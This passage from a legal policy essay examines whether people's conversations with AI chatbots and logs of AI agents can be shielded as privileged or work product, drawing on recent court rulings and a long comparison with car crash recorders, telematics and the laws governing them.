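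Heppner claimed that his conversations with Claude were privileged. Rakoff thought the claim failed on the ground alone that Claude is not a lawyer. Some commentators had compared Claude to an online word processor, but Rakoff answered that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either. He also quoted Robbins on the need for a trusting human relationship.

Rakoff also found that the exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training and might disclose them to outsiders, including regulators, even without a subpoena. He cited the January order in the New York Times case, where Judge Stein gave little weight to users' privacy in chats they had voluntarily shared with OpenAI.

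Rakoff found Heppner's purpose a closer question, because Heppner said he had used Claude to prepare to talk to his lawyers. The lawyers had not asked him to, so Rakoff considered only whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer and could not give formal advice. Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had directed the work, Claude might arguably have acted like the accountant in *Kovel*, whose conversations with a client could be privileged. Heppner could not make the documents privileged by sending them to his lawyers afterwards. Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed in anything privileged, he had given up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic.

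Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit or trial. Rakoff held that the doctrine's purpose was to protect lawyers' thinking. Heppner had written the documents on his own initiative, and his lawyers conceded that the documents affected the defence strategy but did not reflect it when he wrote them. A federal rule exempts a defendant's own defence papers from pretrial discovery, but Rakoff found that the rule did not apply because the FBI had seized these documents under a warrant. He also declined to follow *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), in which a magistrate judge of the same court had protected material that a litigant prepared without a lawyer's direction.

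A jury convicted Heppner of securities fraud, wire fraud, conspiracy and making false statements to auditors on 7 May 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US v. Heppner, 25 Cr. 503* (2025). The verdict doesn't show whether the Claude documents affected the outcome.

Lawyers have found the privilege ruling easier to accept than the work-product ruling. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the privilege ruling on the ground that a user converses with an AI model. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls the work-product ruling surprising.

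### Warner, Morgan and Tremblay

On the day Rakoff announced his decision, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected another litigant's AI records. Sohyon Warner, who had no lawyer, was suing Gilbarco for employment discrimination, and the company demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the case. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Patti (2026) rejected the demand because it came too late and because the material was irrelevant or, at best, not worth the burden of producing it. Patti also held that the material was Warner's work product.

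Gilbarco argued that Warner had lost work-product protection by using ChatGPT. Patti replied that people lose it by disclosing material to an adversary, or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands. He wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons", and that Gilbarco's preoccupation with Warner's use of AI "needs to abate".

Archie Morgan, who was also suing over employment discrimination without a lawyer, won a more limited victory on 30 March. His opponent, V2X, suspected he had put its confidential information into an AI tool and wanted to know which one he was using. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Dominguez Braswell (2026) held that the federal work-product rule protects what a party prepares, whether or not the party has a lawyer. She distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case in which the defendant had acted apart from his lawyers, whereas Morgan was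 representing himself.

She also took a more generous view of confidentiality than Rakoff had. She reasoned that nearly all electronic communication passes through some company's systems, and that people don't give up all privacy by having Gmail accounts. Her view seems better, since Rakoff's reasoning about privacy policies could threaten the confidentiality of a lot of ordinary email. Four months after Rakoff's opinion, the Supreme Court took a similar view of data that people store with Google in *Chatrie*, though that case concerned police searches rather than privilege.

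Still, Morgan had to name any tool he had used with V2X's confidential information, because he had not shown how the name would reveal his strategy. Dominguez Braswell also barred both sides from putting such information into an AI tool unless the provider's contract prohibited training on it, limited disclosure to others and allowed deletion. She admitted that this would rule out most cheap or free tools and put people without lawyers at a disadvantage. Roth and Wexler say her discussion of work product was arguably unnecessary, since V2X had asked only for the tool's name. If so, other judges have less reason to follow it.

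In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, lawyers for authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement tested ChatGPT with their own prompts and put some of the results in the complaint. OpenAI wanted the unsuccessful tests too. A magistrate judge ordered the lawyers to hand them over, but Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overruled that order on 8 August 2024. She found that the prompts contained the lawyers' "mental impressions and opinions about how to interrogate ChatGPT", as WLF's *Uncharted Waters* (2025) recounts.

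According to McGuireWoods (2024), the authors had waived protection for the prompts behind the results in their complaint but not for the others. The magistrate judge had treated all of the prompts as factual material, and disclosing part of such material can waive protection for the rest. Martínez-Olguín treated them as a record of the lawyers' opinions. eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs* (2024) explains that an opponent can get these through waiver only if the opinions are themselves at issue and the need for them is compelling.

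Expert witnesses get less protection. In December 2026, Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* reported on a federal case in which an expert's team had used AI prompts to choose documents for her to review. The judge ruled that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, so the opposing side was entitled to them, but nobody had kept a complete record.

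An article in the National Law Review argues that *Heppner* and *Warner* are compatible because only one of the litigants had lawyers. That explains the outcomes, but Rakoff's view that work product exists to protect lawyers' thinking is hard to reconcile with Dominguez Braswell's reading of the civil rule. The article also notes that no court has yet ruled on a client's use of a business version of an AI tool on a lawyer's instructions. These decisions all come from trial courts, so judges elsewhere need not follow them.

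### How far the existing privileges reach

Roth and Wexler, law professors at Berkeley and Columbia, think Rakoff asked the wrong question about privilege. Clients and lawyers have always needed help from nonlawyers, such as interpreters and accountants. *Kovel* protects conversations with these helpers if they are "necessary, or at least highly useful" for the client's consultation with the lawyer. Other courts are stricter, and one federal appeals court requires the helper to be nearly indispensable.

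On Roth and Wexler's reading, the lawyer doesn't have to choose the helper. The court in *Kovel* saw no significant difference between an interpreter the lawyer supplies and one the client brings. In *Farahmand v. Jamshidi* (2005), a court protected notes that a client wrote in Farsi to help him talk to his lawyer, even though his son-in-law was there to interpret. A client might similarly use a chatbot to organise events into a timeline or put a problem into words a lawyer would understand. Roth and Wexler are particularly concerned about people whose public defenders have too many cases to do the research.

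Robbins reads *Kovel* more narrowly, as covering helpers who enable the lawyer to give advice. On this view, a person who consults a chatbot alone isn't talking to the lawyer's agent, and a later meeting with the lawyer can't change that. The language in *Kovel* supports Roth and Wexler on who may choose the helper. But the interpreter in *Kovel* was there to help a client and a lawyer understand each other, and asking Claude for possible defences is rather different. Roth and Wexler accept that the privilege would not cover every request for a second opinion and that Heppner himself might have lost under their test.

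They also disagree about confidentiality. Robbins stresses that providers may keep conversations, use them to improve their models and change their privacy terms. Roth and Wexler reply that the legal test is whether the client took reasonable steps to keep a secret. For example, a client who confides in an impostor keeps the privilege if the client reasonably believed the impostor was a lawyer. They also think training on prompts is unlikely to reveal an identified client's confession to anyone else.

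Roth and Wexler's argument about work product is stronger because the rules support it. The civil rule protects material prepared "by or for another party or its representative", and the criminal discovery rule mentions documents "made by the defendant". But in a civil case, an opponent can obtain a party's factual material by showing a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi has also held that the doctrine doesn't cover what clients prepare themselves, despite the rule's wording.

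Robbins fears that people would exploit a broader privilege by putting damaging material through an AI tool and then claiming it was secret. Courts would have to decide why someone wrote each prompt, and people would be tempted to put labels such as "legal mode" on ordinary conversations. Roth and Wexler answer that the person claiming protection has to prove it applies, and that an existing exception removes lawyer-client privilege from communications that further a crime or fraud. Sharing an existing document with a lawyer doesn't make it privileged, as Rakoff noted, so pasting a garage invoice into a chatbot wouldn't protect the invoice.

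Both sides would let a court see a private confession. In Roth and Wexler's example, a client tells a lawyer "I robbed the bank" and writes the same thing in a diary. The conversation is privileged, but police who find the diary under a warrant can use the confession in it. Robbins likewise objects that an AI privilege would give words typed to a machine more protection than the same words in a notebook.

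None of this helps the car seller much, because the seller wasn't seeking a lawyer's help and no lawsuit was expected when the agent wrote the listing. Existing law might protect questions the seller asked the agent after the buyer threatened to sue, such as how to respond to the claim, but the buyer could still get the log of the sale.

### When the record shows actions

Lawyer-client privilege covers communications but, as Roth and Wexler explain, it does not cover conduct merely because a lawyer witnessed it. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court made clear that clients can keep secret what they told their lawyers but can't withhold a relevant fact just because they mentioned it to a lawyer.

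Patti made the same distinction in *Warner* when he let Gilbarco withhold two internal investigation reports. He noted that Warner had the names of the people the company's lawyers had interviewed and could have questioned them about the facts herself.

A litigant could therefore still prove a purchase or a money transfer even if the conversation that led to it were privileged. In the car sale, that covers the listing, the messages and the payment. The buyer's lawyer could also ask the seller under oath whether the gearbox slipped before the sale, and the seller could not refuse to answer just because the agent already had that information.

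The instruction "leave that out" is harder to classify. It is a communication, but it is also how the seller got the agent to omit the defect, so unlike a diary entry, it affected the buyer. The closest comparison may be an order to an employee. If the owner of a car dealership emailed a salesperson not to mention a gearbox defect, the buyer could normally get the email in discovery. If a privilege covered the same words when the owner typed them to an agent, a business could hide how it made decisions by replacing its staff with agents. Robbins's concern about hiding evidence is therefore more serious for agents than for chatbots.

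The parts of a log are also hard to separate. A tool call might read "remove gearbox sentence, as user asked", which records both an edit and a private instruction. The seller's tap on "post" shows approval, but it may mean little without the conversation before it. A judge could read the disputed passages privately and black out some of them, as judges already do with privileged documents. That would be manageable for the sale of one car but very slow for a company whose agents complete thousands of sales.

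### Restricting use instead of access

Robbins proposes protecting confidentiality by statute, instead of by privilege, in sensitive settings such as mental-health support. The law would limit how long providers keep conversations and what they do with them, and judges would supervise disclosure. Relevant evidence could still reach a jury. A use restriction would hinder the user's opponents more, because a judge would have to exclude the protected material even if it were relevant. Regulators could still read it.

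American courts already bar some uses of evidence while allowing others. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person can't use repairs made after an accident to prove that the owner was negligent, but can use them to prove a disputed point such as who controlled the property. The law also limits the use of some safety records in aviation and medicine.

A workable rule for agents might protect the user's private words and the model's reasoning text but leave actions and approvals open. The table below compares this rule with Arizona's failed bill and existing law. "Open" means the buyer could use the material if it was relevant and the buyer could obtain it.

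| Part of the record | Arizona's bill | Existing privileges | Restriction on private words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The gearbox slips" | Open | Open | Closed to the buyer, readable by overseers |
| "Do I have to tell the buyer?" | Probably privileged, unless it furthered a fraud | Open, as no lawyer was involved | Closed to the buyer, readable by overseers |
| "Leave that out" | Open | Open | Closed to the buyer, readable by overseers |
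| The listing, messages and payment | Open | Open | Open |
| Questions about the lawsuit after the buyer complains | Probably privileged | Protected as work product in some courts | Closed to the buyer, readable by overseers |

This restriction has a clear advantage over recording less. Even if the agent never mentioned the gearbox in a draft, the honest seller's remark is still in the log, and the seller can choose to show it to the jury.

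But a seller with that choice could show the jury "the gearbox slips" and withhold "leave that out", just as the lawyers in *Tremblay* could put favourable tests in their complaint and withhold the others. The rule would have to open the whole exchange about the gearbox as soon as the seller relied on any of it. Jurors might also suspect any seller who kept the log closed, since an honest one would usually want to open it. A judge could forbid the buyer's lawyer from mentioning the refusal, but the buyer would still draw conclusions from it when deciding whether to settle.

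The rule would also have to say whether investigators could use the log for leads. Suppose a regulator's staff read about the gearbox and told the police, who then found the garage invoice. If the rule excluded only the log, the invoice could still be used against the seller. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court allowed the government to compel testimony if neither the testimony nor anything derived from it was used against the witness, and required prosecutors to prove that their evidence came from an independent source. Applying that standard to agent logs would protect users well, but it would give overseers a strong reason not to share what they read with the police, and it could lead to long disputes about where each piece of evidence came from.

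The provider should not get the same protection, because the seller or the buyer may need the log to sue the provider. But if the buyer sued the seller and the provider together, the provider might want to read "leave that out" to the jury to show that it was not at fault. The judge could tell jurors to ignore those words when considering the claim against the seller, but they might find that impossible. The judge could instead hold two trials, but that would be expensive for a dispute over one car.

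With this protection, the buyer would lose what might be the only direct proof of fraud. An exception for fraud would help, but if an allegation were enough to open the log, most buyers with a complaint like this one would allege fraud. Courts have faced the same difficulty with lawyer-client privilege. In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the Supreme Court let judges read disputed material privately if other evidence gave them a reasonable basis to think it might reveal a crime or fraud. A garage invoice dated before the sale could meet that standard. The judge would then read the exchange about the gearbox, and the buyer could use "leave that out" as evidence if it proved the fraud. Without an invoice or similar evidence, the log would stay closed, and sellers who hid their fraud carefully would sometimes win.

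## Whether records help or harm the person recorded: evidence from cars

The three positions on agent logs rest partly on different guesses about who will use them. Supporters of full logs expect records to clear innocent people as well as convict guilty ones. Supporters of leaner logs expect them to serve mainly insurers, opponents and police, who can afford experts to read them. Supporters of use restrictions think both could happen, and want to allow only the good uses. AI agents are too new for anyone to know who is right, but cars have recorded their drivers for more than 20 years.

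Event data recorders and telematics are both often called "black boxes", but they expose drivers to very different risks. An event data recorder saves a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash and keeps the data inside the car. Telematics is driving and location data that a car or app sends continuously to a manufacturer, insurer or other company.

### What a crash recorder saves

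The recorder is usually part of the computer that fires the airbags. It continually overwrites its old readings with new ones, and keeps the last few seconds only if a crash or near-crash is severe enough to trigger it. Data from a crash that sets off the airbags is generally kept permanently, but later data may overwrite the record of a milder event.

In 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, wrote a federal rule, 49 CFR Part 563, that standardises what recorders save. The rule doesn't require carmakers to fit recorders, but an advocacy group quoted in NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) estimates that more than 99% of vehicles have one. A recorder must save 15 basic measures, including speed, braking and crash severity. Some also save location, though the rule doesn't require that or any other data that identifies a person.

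Under the 2006 rule, the recorder had to keep five seconds of data from before the crash, with two readings a second. In December 2024, NHTSA raised this to 20 seconds and ten readings a second, which increases the number of speed readings from about ten to about 200. Its researchers had found that five seconds captured less than 1% of the time involved in crossing an intersection, while 20 seconds would cover up to 95% of the stages. With the longer record, both investigators and the driver's lawyer could see whether the driver had rolled through a stop sign.

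Carmakers were supposed to comply by 1 September 2027, but in May 2026 NHTSA gave them longer. Each large carmaker must now make a quarter of the recorder-equipped vehicles it builds comply from 1 September 2028, with the share rising by a quarter each year to 100% from 1 September 2031. The upgrade costs only $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle, but carmakers said that redesigning models midway through production would be expensive and that some might switch their recorders off instead, which is legal because recorders are voluntary. A regulator that set strict standards for voluntary agent logs could face the same threat.

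NHTSA admits it can't quantify the safety benefit of the longer recordings, and it had the same difficulty in 2006. It expects better data to help investigators reconstruct crashes and regulators write better rules, which is plausible. But after two decades of recorder data, the agency still can't estimate how many lives the recorders save.

### The Driver Privacy Act

Congress dealt with access to recorders in the Driver Privacy Act of 2015. The Act makes the data the property of the car's owner, or of the lessee if the car is leased, and bars everyone else from retrieving it, with five exceptions. Mondaq's *Driver Privacy Act of 2015 Addresses Privacy Concerns for Data Collected* lists them:

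- a court or other judicial or administrative authority allows it;
- the owner or lessee consents in writing, electronically or in an audio recording;
- federal law authorises an investigation or inspection;
- medical staff need the data to treat people after a crash;
- researchers use it to study road safety without revealing whose it is.

Because of the court exception, the Act gives drivers little protection in a lawsuit. Someone the driver injured can ask a judge for the data and show it to a jury, subject to the usual rules of evidence. In that respect, the Act resembles the first position on agent logs, which leaves access to the courts. But the Act also states clearly who owns the data. Users of AI agents have no such statement, and neither did the people whose chats OpenAI had to hand over.

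But the Act protects the car's owner, who may not be the driver. An employer can consent to a download from a company car, much as the dealership could hand over the salesperson's log. The law firm Hirst Applegate points out that the Act requires the consent of "an owner", who need not have owned the car at the time of the accident. An insurer that pays for a wrecked car and takes ownership of it might therefore be able to consent to downloading the data itself.

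### Three courts on warrants

Courts have disagreed about whether police need a warrant to read a recorder in a car they have already seized. In *People v. Diaz* (2013), a California Court of Appeal case, Elva Diaz drove drunk on the wrong side of a road and killed an 18-year-old in an oncoming car. More than a year later, officers cut through the carpet under the driver's seat of her Chevrolet Tahoe and downloaded the recorder's data without a warrant. The data showed that, on a road with a 50 mph limit, the Tahoe was travelling at 84 mph five seconds before the impact and 76 mph one second before, with the accelerator almost fully pressed.

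The court held that Diaz had no reasonable expectation of privacy in her speed or braking on a public road, because radar guns and brake lights reveal both to anyone nearby. It also reasoned that the truck was the instrument of the crime, so police could examine its parts as they would examine bloodstains. It thought the jury would have convicted her without the data, given her blood alcohol level and her admission that she had crossed the double yellow lines. Two years earlier, another California panel had recognised a privacy right in recorder data in *People v. Xinos*, but the state's highest court ordered that opinion left unpublished, so other courts couldn't rely on it.

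In *State of Florida v. Charles Wiley Worsham, Jr* (2017), the Florida District Court of Appeal rejected the reasoning in *Diaz*. Worsham's passenger had died in a high-speed crash, and police downloaded data from his car's recorder 12 days later without a warrant. When they applied for one afterward, a judge refused because they had already done the search. Two of the three appeal judges held that Worsham had a reasonable expectation of privacy, because a recorder saves more than a bystander can see and getting the data out takes expensive equipment and a trained specialist. They found further support in the Driver Privacy Act. The dissenting judge answered that, unlike a phone, this recorder held no photographs, passwords or location history.

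In *Mobley v. The State* (2019), the Supreme Court of Georgia reached the same result as the Florida court without deciding whether the data was private, which it called "a close question." A Corvette had pulled out of a driveway into the path of Victor Mobley's Dodge Charger, and both people in the Corvette died. At the scene, an officer got into the Charger and plugged a device into its data port to download its data. The justices held that physically entering a person's car to get information is a search, whatever the car's data reveals, so the police had needed a warrant. Police obtained one the next day to remove the recorders, but the justices ruled that it did not make the earlier download admissible.

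By October 2019, only six appellate opinions from five state court systems had dealt with the issue, according to *Automobile Event Data Recorders, and the Future of the Fourth Amendment*. *Chatrie* has since weakened the argument that a short recording deserves no protection, though it concerned data stored by Google. These rulings have modest practical value for drivers, because police will usually have probable cause after a fatal crash, and a warrant requirement then mostly penalizes officers who fail to get a warrant.

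### Convictions and acquittals

Data from Brittny Ziegler's car helped convict her of criminal vehicular operation and reckless driving. According to MPR News' *Court* (2014), she sped up to teach a lesson to a driver who had passed her on a Minnesota highway, and collided with the other car. The State Patrol downloaded the data from her car's computer, and one of its experts explained it to the jury. She appealed, claiming a right to confront her accuser, but the Minnesota Court of Appeals ruled that the right didn't extend to her car.

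That ruling makes sense for a speed reading but would be harder to apply to an agent's reasoning text, which can contain opinions about the user. If a prosecutor read the jury the line "the seller would probably prefer not to mention this", the seller would have good reason to want to cross-examine whoever wrote it.

In Britain, a record cleared Neil Herron, a technology entrepreneur from Sunderland, of speeding. In January 2014 a police laser device clocked him at 40 mph in a 30 mph zone. He was trying out a telematics device at the time, and its data put him well below the limit. He contested the charge, using insurance that covered legal costs, and after 19 months the magistrates found in his favour (*Driver uses telematics device to prove speeding ticket was wrong*, Highways Magazine, 2015). Without the data, he could only have denied speeding, as a guilty driver would also have done.

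In a more serious case, prosecutors in Cleveland charged Michael Beard with murdering his seven-month-old daughter. They said he suffocated her at 4:45 one morning in 2011. Beard's car had a plug-in device from Snapshot, a programme run by the insurer Progressive. Claims Journal's *Progressive Insurance Device Helps Clear Ohio Man in Death* (2013) reports that the device showed he had switched off the engine at 4:44 and switched it on again three minutes later. His lawyer argued that in those minutes Beard had found the baby not breathing and rushed back to the car.

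Beard had changed his story, which gave jurors a reason to doubt his word. But Consumerist's *Progressive Snapshot Car-Monitoring Device Helps Man Beat Murder Charge* (2013) reports that they acquitted him after an hour. The device recorded only what the car did, and the times it recorded are consistent with Beard being at home at 4:45, when prosecutors said he killed her. The data helped him because a lawyer could fit it to an innocent explanation, and prosecutors could have tried to fit it to a guilty one.

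In *Mobley*, the data from one driver's car cleared the other driver. Officers first thought the Corvette driver had caused the crash by pulling out, but the download showed that Mobley had been driving at nearly 100 mph. The Corvette driver was dead and could not have answered the accusation. This strongly supports the argument that people who never chose a recording system may still need its records.

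We can't tell from cases like these whether recorders help more drivers than they harm. Appeals overrepresent the harm because convicted drivers bring most of them. If the data shows early on that a driver did nothing wrong, prosecutors may never file charges, so there is no judgment. Companies that sell data services have the opposite bias. In *Analysis of ECM Data Showed Truck Driver Properly Maneuvered*, for example, the consultancy ESi gives its own account of how engine data helped a truck driver whose charges were later dismissed. ESi would be unlikely to publicize a case in which the data hurt its client.

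The cases do show that access is unequal. Police have the download equipment and the experts, but a driver who wants to use the same data has to pay for both. Herron had insurance to cover his costs.

### Data that the company holds

Telematics changes who can get the record. A crash recorder stays in the car, so someone who wants its data normally has to find the car and plug in a device. With telematics, they can ask the company that holds the data.

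According to Progressive's *Snapshot Privacy Statement*, its plug-in device records speed, time of day and when someone unplugs it, and may also record location. Drivers who use the phone app see only part of the data the company has. *Hit and run* (2024), a forensic study of the app, looked for data that investigators could extract from Progressive's servers beyond what the app shows the driver. The car seller would be in a similar position to the driver with an agent's log.

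Such data has helped convict drivers as well as clear them. In Britain, Omar Tariq hit and killed a pedestrian in 2014, and police experts used telematics data to show that he had been driving more than 20 mph over the limit. He pleaded guilty to causing death by dangerous driving and received more than three years in prison, according to a post from the University of Richmond.

An inquiry by two Democratic senators, published in April 2024, found that Toyota, Nissan, Subaru, Volkswagen, BMW, Mazda, Mercedes-Benz and Kia would give the government location data in response to a subpoena, which needs no judge's approval (Wyden and Markey, 2024). Volkswagen asked for a warrant only if the demand covered more than about a week. GM, Honda, Ford, Tesla and Stellantis required a warrant except in emergencies or with the customer's consent, and Hyundai required a warrant or another court order. In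 July, Senator Wyden's office (2024) added Volvo to the companies that required a warrant.

The industry had publicly promised in 2014 to require a warrant or court order before releasing location data. Kelley Blue Book's *Lawmakers* reports that the carmakers' trade association disputed the senators' account, saying that companies release location data only in limited circumstances, such as when they receive a warrant or court order. But the eight companies had confirmed their policies to the senators, which is better evidence than a general denial. The inquiry covered policies and did not count the subpoenas the companies had answered. After *Chatrie*, police who use a subpoena to get location records risk having a court exclude the records, but opponents in civil suits face no such limit.

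The companies varied even more in how long they kept location data. Hyundai kept it for up to 15 years, Toyota for up to ten and Honda for up to seven. Mercedes-Benz stored only the place where the car was last parked, and Tesla received location data only after a serious event such as a collision. Of the companies that replied, only Tesla had a policy of telling customers about government demands for data. The senators concluded that never collecting the data protects customers far more than any policy on answering those demands. This is also the main argument for having AI agents log less.

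Police have also tried to turn a car's connection into a listening device. In *The Company v. United States* (2003), the FBI had obtained court orders requiring an in-car assistance company to let agents hear conversations inside a customer's vehicle. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the company because the listening stopped the customer's emergency service from working, so the company might have lost if its system could have supported both at once.

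### General Motors and the insurers

Drivers are far more likely to pay a higher insurance premium because of their data than to face a jury. The clearest example is Smart Driver, a feature of OnStar, the General Motors (GM) service for navigation and emergency help. Customers understood Smart Driver as a way to assess their own driving.

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused GM of using a misleading sign-up process and selling drivers' data without proper consent. According to the FTC, GM collected some drivers' locations as often as every three seconds, along with each instance of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving. GM sold the data to consumer reporting agencies, and insurers used their reports to set prices and refuse cover. One customer complained to GM, "now you're making me pay more to my insurance company".

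Like GM, Honda and Hyundai shared drivers' data. Both confirmed that they had given it to Verisk, a company that scored drivers for insurers, according to a later letter from Wyden and Markey.

GM settled, and the FTC finalized the order in January 2026 (MLex, *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data*, 2026). The order bars GM from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. The FTC says that for 20 years GM must get customers' express consent before collecting, using or sharing data from their cars, with exceptions such as emergencies, and must let customers obtain and delete that data. Drivers can still send their data directly to an insurer for a discount.

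Bloomberg Law's *General Motors to Pay $12 Million to End Driver Data Probe* (2026) reports that GM agreed in May 2026 to pay $12.75 million to settle California's own case over the data of hundreds of thousands of Californians, subject to a court's approval. GM made about $20 million nationwide from the sales, according to the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office.

California Insider's *General Motors to Pay California $12.75 Million Over Consumer Data Violations* reports that the state's investigators also found the sales had not raised Californians' premiums, because state law forbids insurers to set rates with driving data. This is some of the best evidence from the car industry for restricting how data is used, because the law protected drivers from higher premiums even though GM broke its promises about who would get the data.

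The success may not carry over to courtrooms. A state regulator must approve California insurers' rates and can check how they were calculated, but nobody can check a juror's reasoning in the same way. The rule also didn't cover other buyers of the data, who might care more about where a driver goes at night than about the price of insurance.

### The European and German designs

The European Union requires crash recorders in cars but tries to limit what they can reveal. Under Regulation 2019/2144, carmakers had to fit them to new models from July 2022 and to all new cars from July 2024, and drivers can't switch them off. The recorder must not store anything that could identify the individual car or its owner, including the last four digits of the car's identification number. National authorities can receive the data only for accident research and analysis, including checking whether safety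 systems deserve approval.

The EU's approach resembles a use restriction, since it aims to provide a record for safety work without creating a file on the driver. Anonymity protects the driver well once the data is in a research database, but poorly at the roadside, because an investigator who takes the recorder from a wreck already knows whose car it is. It is also unclear how far the limit on what authorities may receive stops a prosecutor from seizing the recorder as ordinary evidence, or an accused driver from using it in defence. A restriction that kept the data out of every trial would have hurt a driver like Herron if his only record had been of this type.

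Since 2017, section 63a of Germany's Road Traffic Act has required cars that can drive themselves for part of a journey to store the time and their position whenever control passes between the driver and the automated system, the system prompts the driver to take over, or the system develops a fault. Authorities that punish traffic offences can obtain the data, and the car's keeper must arrange for other people to get it if they need it to bring or defend a claim over a crash involving the car. The data must be deleted after six months, or after three years if there was a crash.

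| Record | What it holds | How long it lasts | Use against the driver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American crash recorder | Seconds of speed, braking and similar data | Until overwritten, or permanently if the airbags fire | Allowed with a court's permission or the owner's consent |
| American telematics | Trips over months or years, often with locations | As long as the company chooses | Allowed, and often possible without involving the driver |
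| EU crash recorder | Seconds of similar data, with nothing that identifies the car | Until overwritten, or locked after a serious crash | Authorities may receive it only for research and analysis |
| German control record | When and where control passed between driver and system | Six months, or three years after a crash | Allowed for traffic offences and crash claims |

The German rule combines parts of two positions on agent logs. The car records very little, as supporters of loyalty would want, but the driver's legal opponents and the police can use what it does record. Legislators could design the rule this way because they knew that what would matter after a crash was whether the person or the machine was driving. The three-year storage period matches Germany's ordinary time limit for civil claims, so the evidence should usually last as long as the right to sue.

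An equivalent for the car sale would record that the agent, not the seller, removed the sentence about the gearbox. That would help an honest seller without storing everything the seller typed. But control of a car passes at a definite moment, while a user and an agent may share a decision. If the seller typed "make it shorter" and the agent cut the sentence about the gearbox, a record with only the labels "user" and "agent" would not show who was responsible.

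### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, recovered data helped injured people prove a case against the carmaker. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the vehicle, and the crash killed her and badly injured him.

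Angulo and Benavides's family wanted the data that the Autopilot computer had saved around the crash. Tesla said it didn't have the data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs then hired a hacker, who recovered the data from a chip in the car's computer. The recovered data showed that within minutes of the crash, the car had sent a file of the data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Tesla later found the file on its servers. The company denied hiding anything and blamed mistakes in how it had handled the request.

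On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee 67%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The data also hurt McGee's position, because it showed him pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. He had already settled with the plaintiffs.

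Tesla's records have also helped the company. After a crash in Spring, Texas, killed two people in 2021, police said they thought nobody had been in the driver's seat. The car's event data showed that someone had been, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot vindicated by event data in highly publicized fatal crash*. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* needed a hacker to find the data in their case, but a manufacturer that holds the data can find it quickly when it helps the company.

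Supporters of full logs can fairly cite this case against letting AI providers decide what to keep. It also supports giving users a copy. If the car had kept its own file in a form its owner could read, nobody would have had to rely on Tesla's search. An agent that runs on a provider's servers leaves no chip for a hacker to examine, so a user who suspected the agent of cutting the gearbox would depend entirely on the provider's honesty and competence.

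### Whether recorders change how people drive

Being recorded could also help people by making them more careful, so that they never need the record as evidence. Researchers have tested this in several ways.

Wouters and Bos studied company fleets in Belgium and the Netherlands for *Traffic accident reduction by monitoring driver behaviour with in-car data recorders* (2000). Of 840 vehicles, 270 carried recorders, and the rest served as a comparison. Accidents fell by about 20% in the vehicles with recorders. The drivers were at work, and their employers could ask them about what the recorders showed.

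Hickman and Hanowski (2011) separated the recording from the feedback in *Use of a video monitoring approach to reduce at-risk driving behaviors in commercial vehicle operations*. Two American trucking companies fitted cameras that saved clips of events such as hard braking. Nobody used the clips for the first four weeks, then managers used them to coach drivers for the next 13. The rate of risky events fell by more than a third at one company and by about half at the other. The cameras ran throughout, but there was no separate control group, so something other than the coaching might explain part of the drop.

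In *Effects of in-vehicle monitoring on the driving behavior of teenagers* (2010), Farmer, Kirley and McCartt followed 84 newly licensed drivers for 24 weeks, using devices that recorded them all. Some heard an alert when they drove badly, some had parents who could see reports online, some had both, and a control group had neither. Speeding fell consistently only when the teenagers heard an alert, believed they could avoid a report by slowing down, and had parents who were receiving report cards.

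Studies of car insurance also suggest that monitoring makes people drive more safely. *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2019) found that customers who accepted monitoring for a possible discount cut their daily hard braking by 21% on average after six months. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) estimated that drivers became about 30% safer while an insurer monitored them. The drivers in both studies volunteered, and others might respond less.

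In all of these studies, drivers either received feedback or knew that someone would act on the data. Drivers with an ordinary crash recorder get no feedback and don't know that anyone will act on its data. A recorder also can't deter drivers who don't know about it, and the trial judge in *Diaz* guessed that the driver didn't know she had one.

These findings, especially the teenagers' results, suggest that an agent would prevent more harm by telling the user about a problem in time to fix it than by storing a log. An agent could warn the seller that leaving out a known defect may be fraud, and make a lasting record only if the seller went ahead anyway. Most honest sellers would correct the listing, and the provider would have no reason to keep the uncorrected draft, which no buyer saw.

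### How far the comparison goes

Crash recorders are the best argument that a record can be useful without exposing much of a person's life, but that is because they save very little. Even under the new American rule, a recorder keeps only 20 seconds of data from before a crash. Someone who instructed an agent for ten minutes a day would produce about 60 hours of instructions a year, which could cover money, health, work and family.

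Agent logs differ from car recorders even more in content than in amount. The trial judge in *Diaz* said the driver had no privacy interest in her car's recorder, noting that "One cannot record communication of any kind on them." The California Court of Appeal added that other people on the road could have seen how fast she was going. Neither reason applies to the instructions given to an agent, which are communications that nobody else saw. The published listing is more like speed on a public road, because the seller meant strangers to read it.

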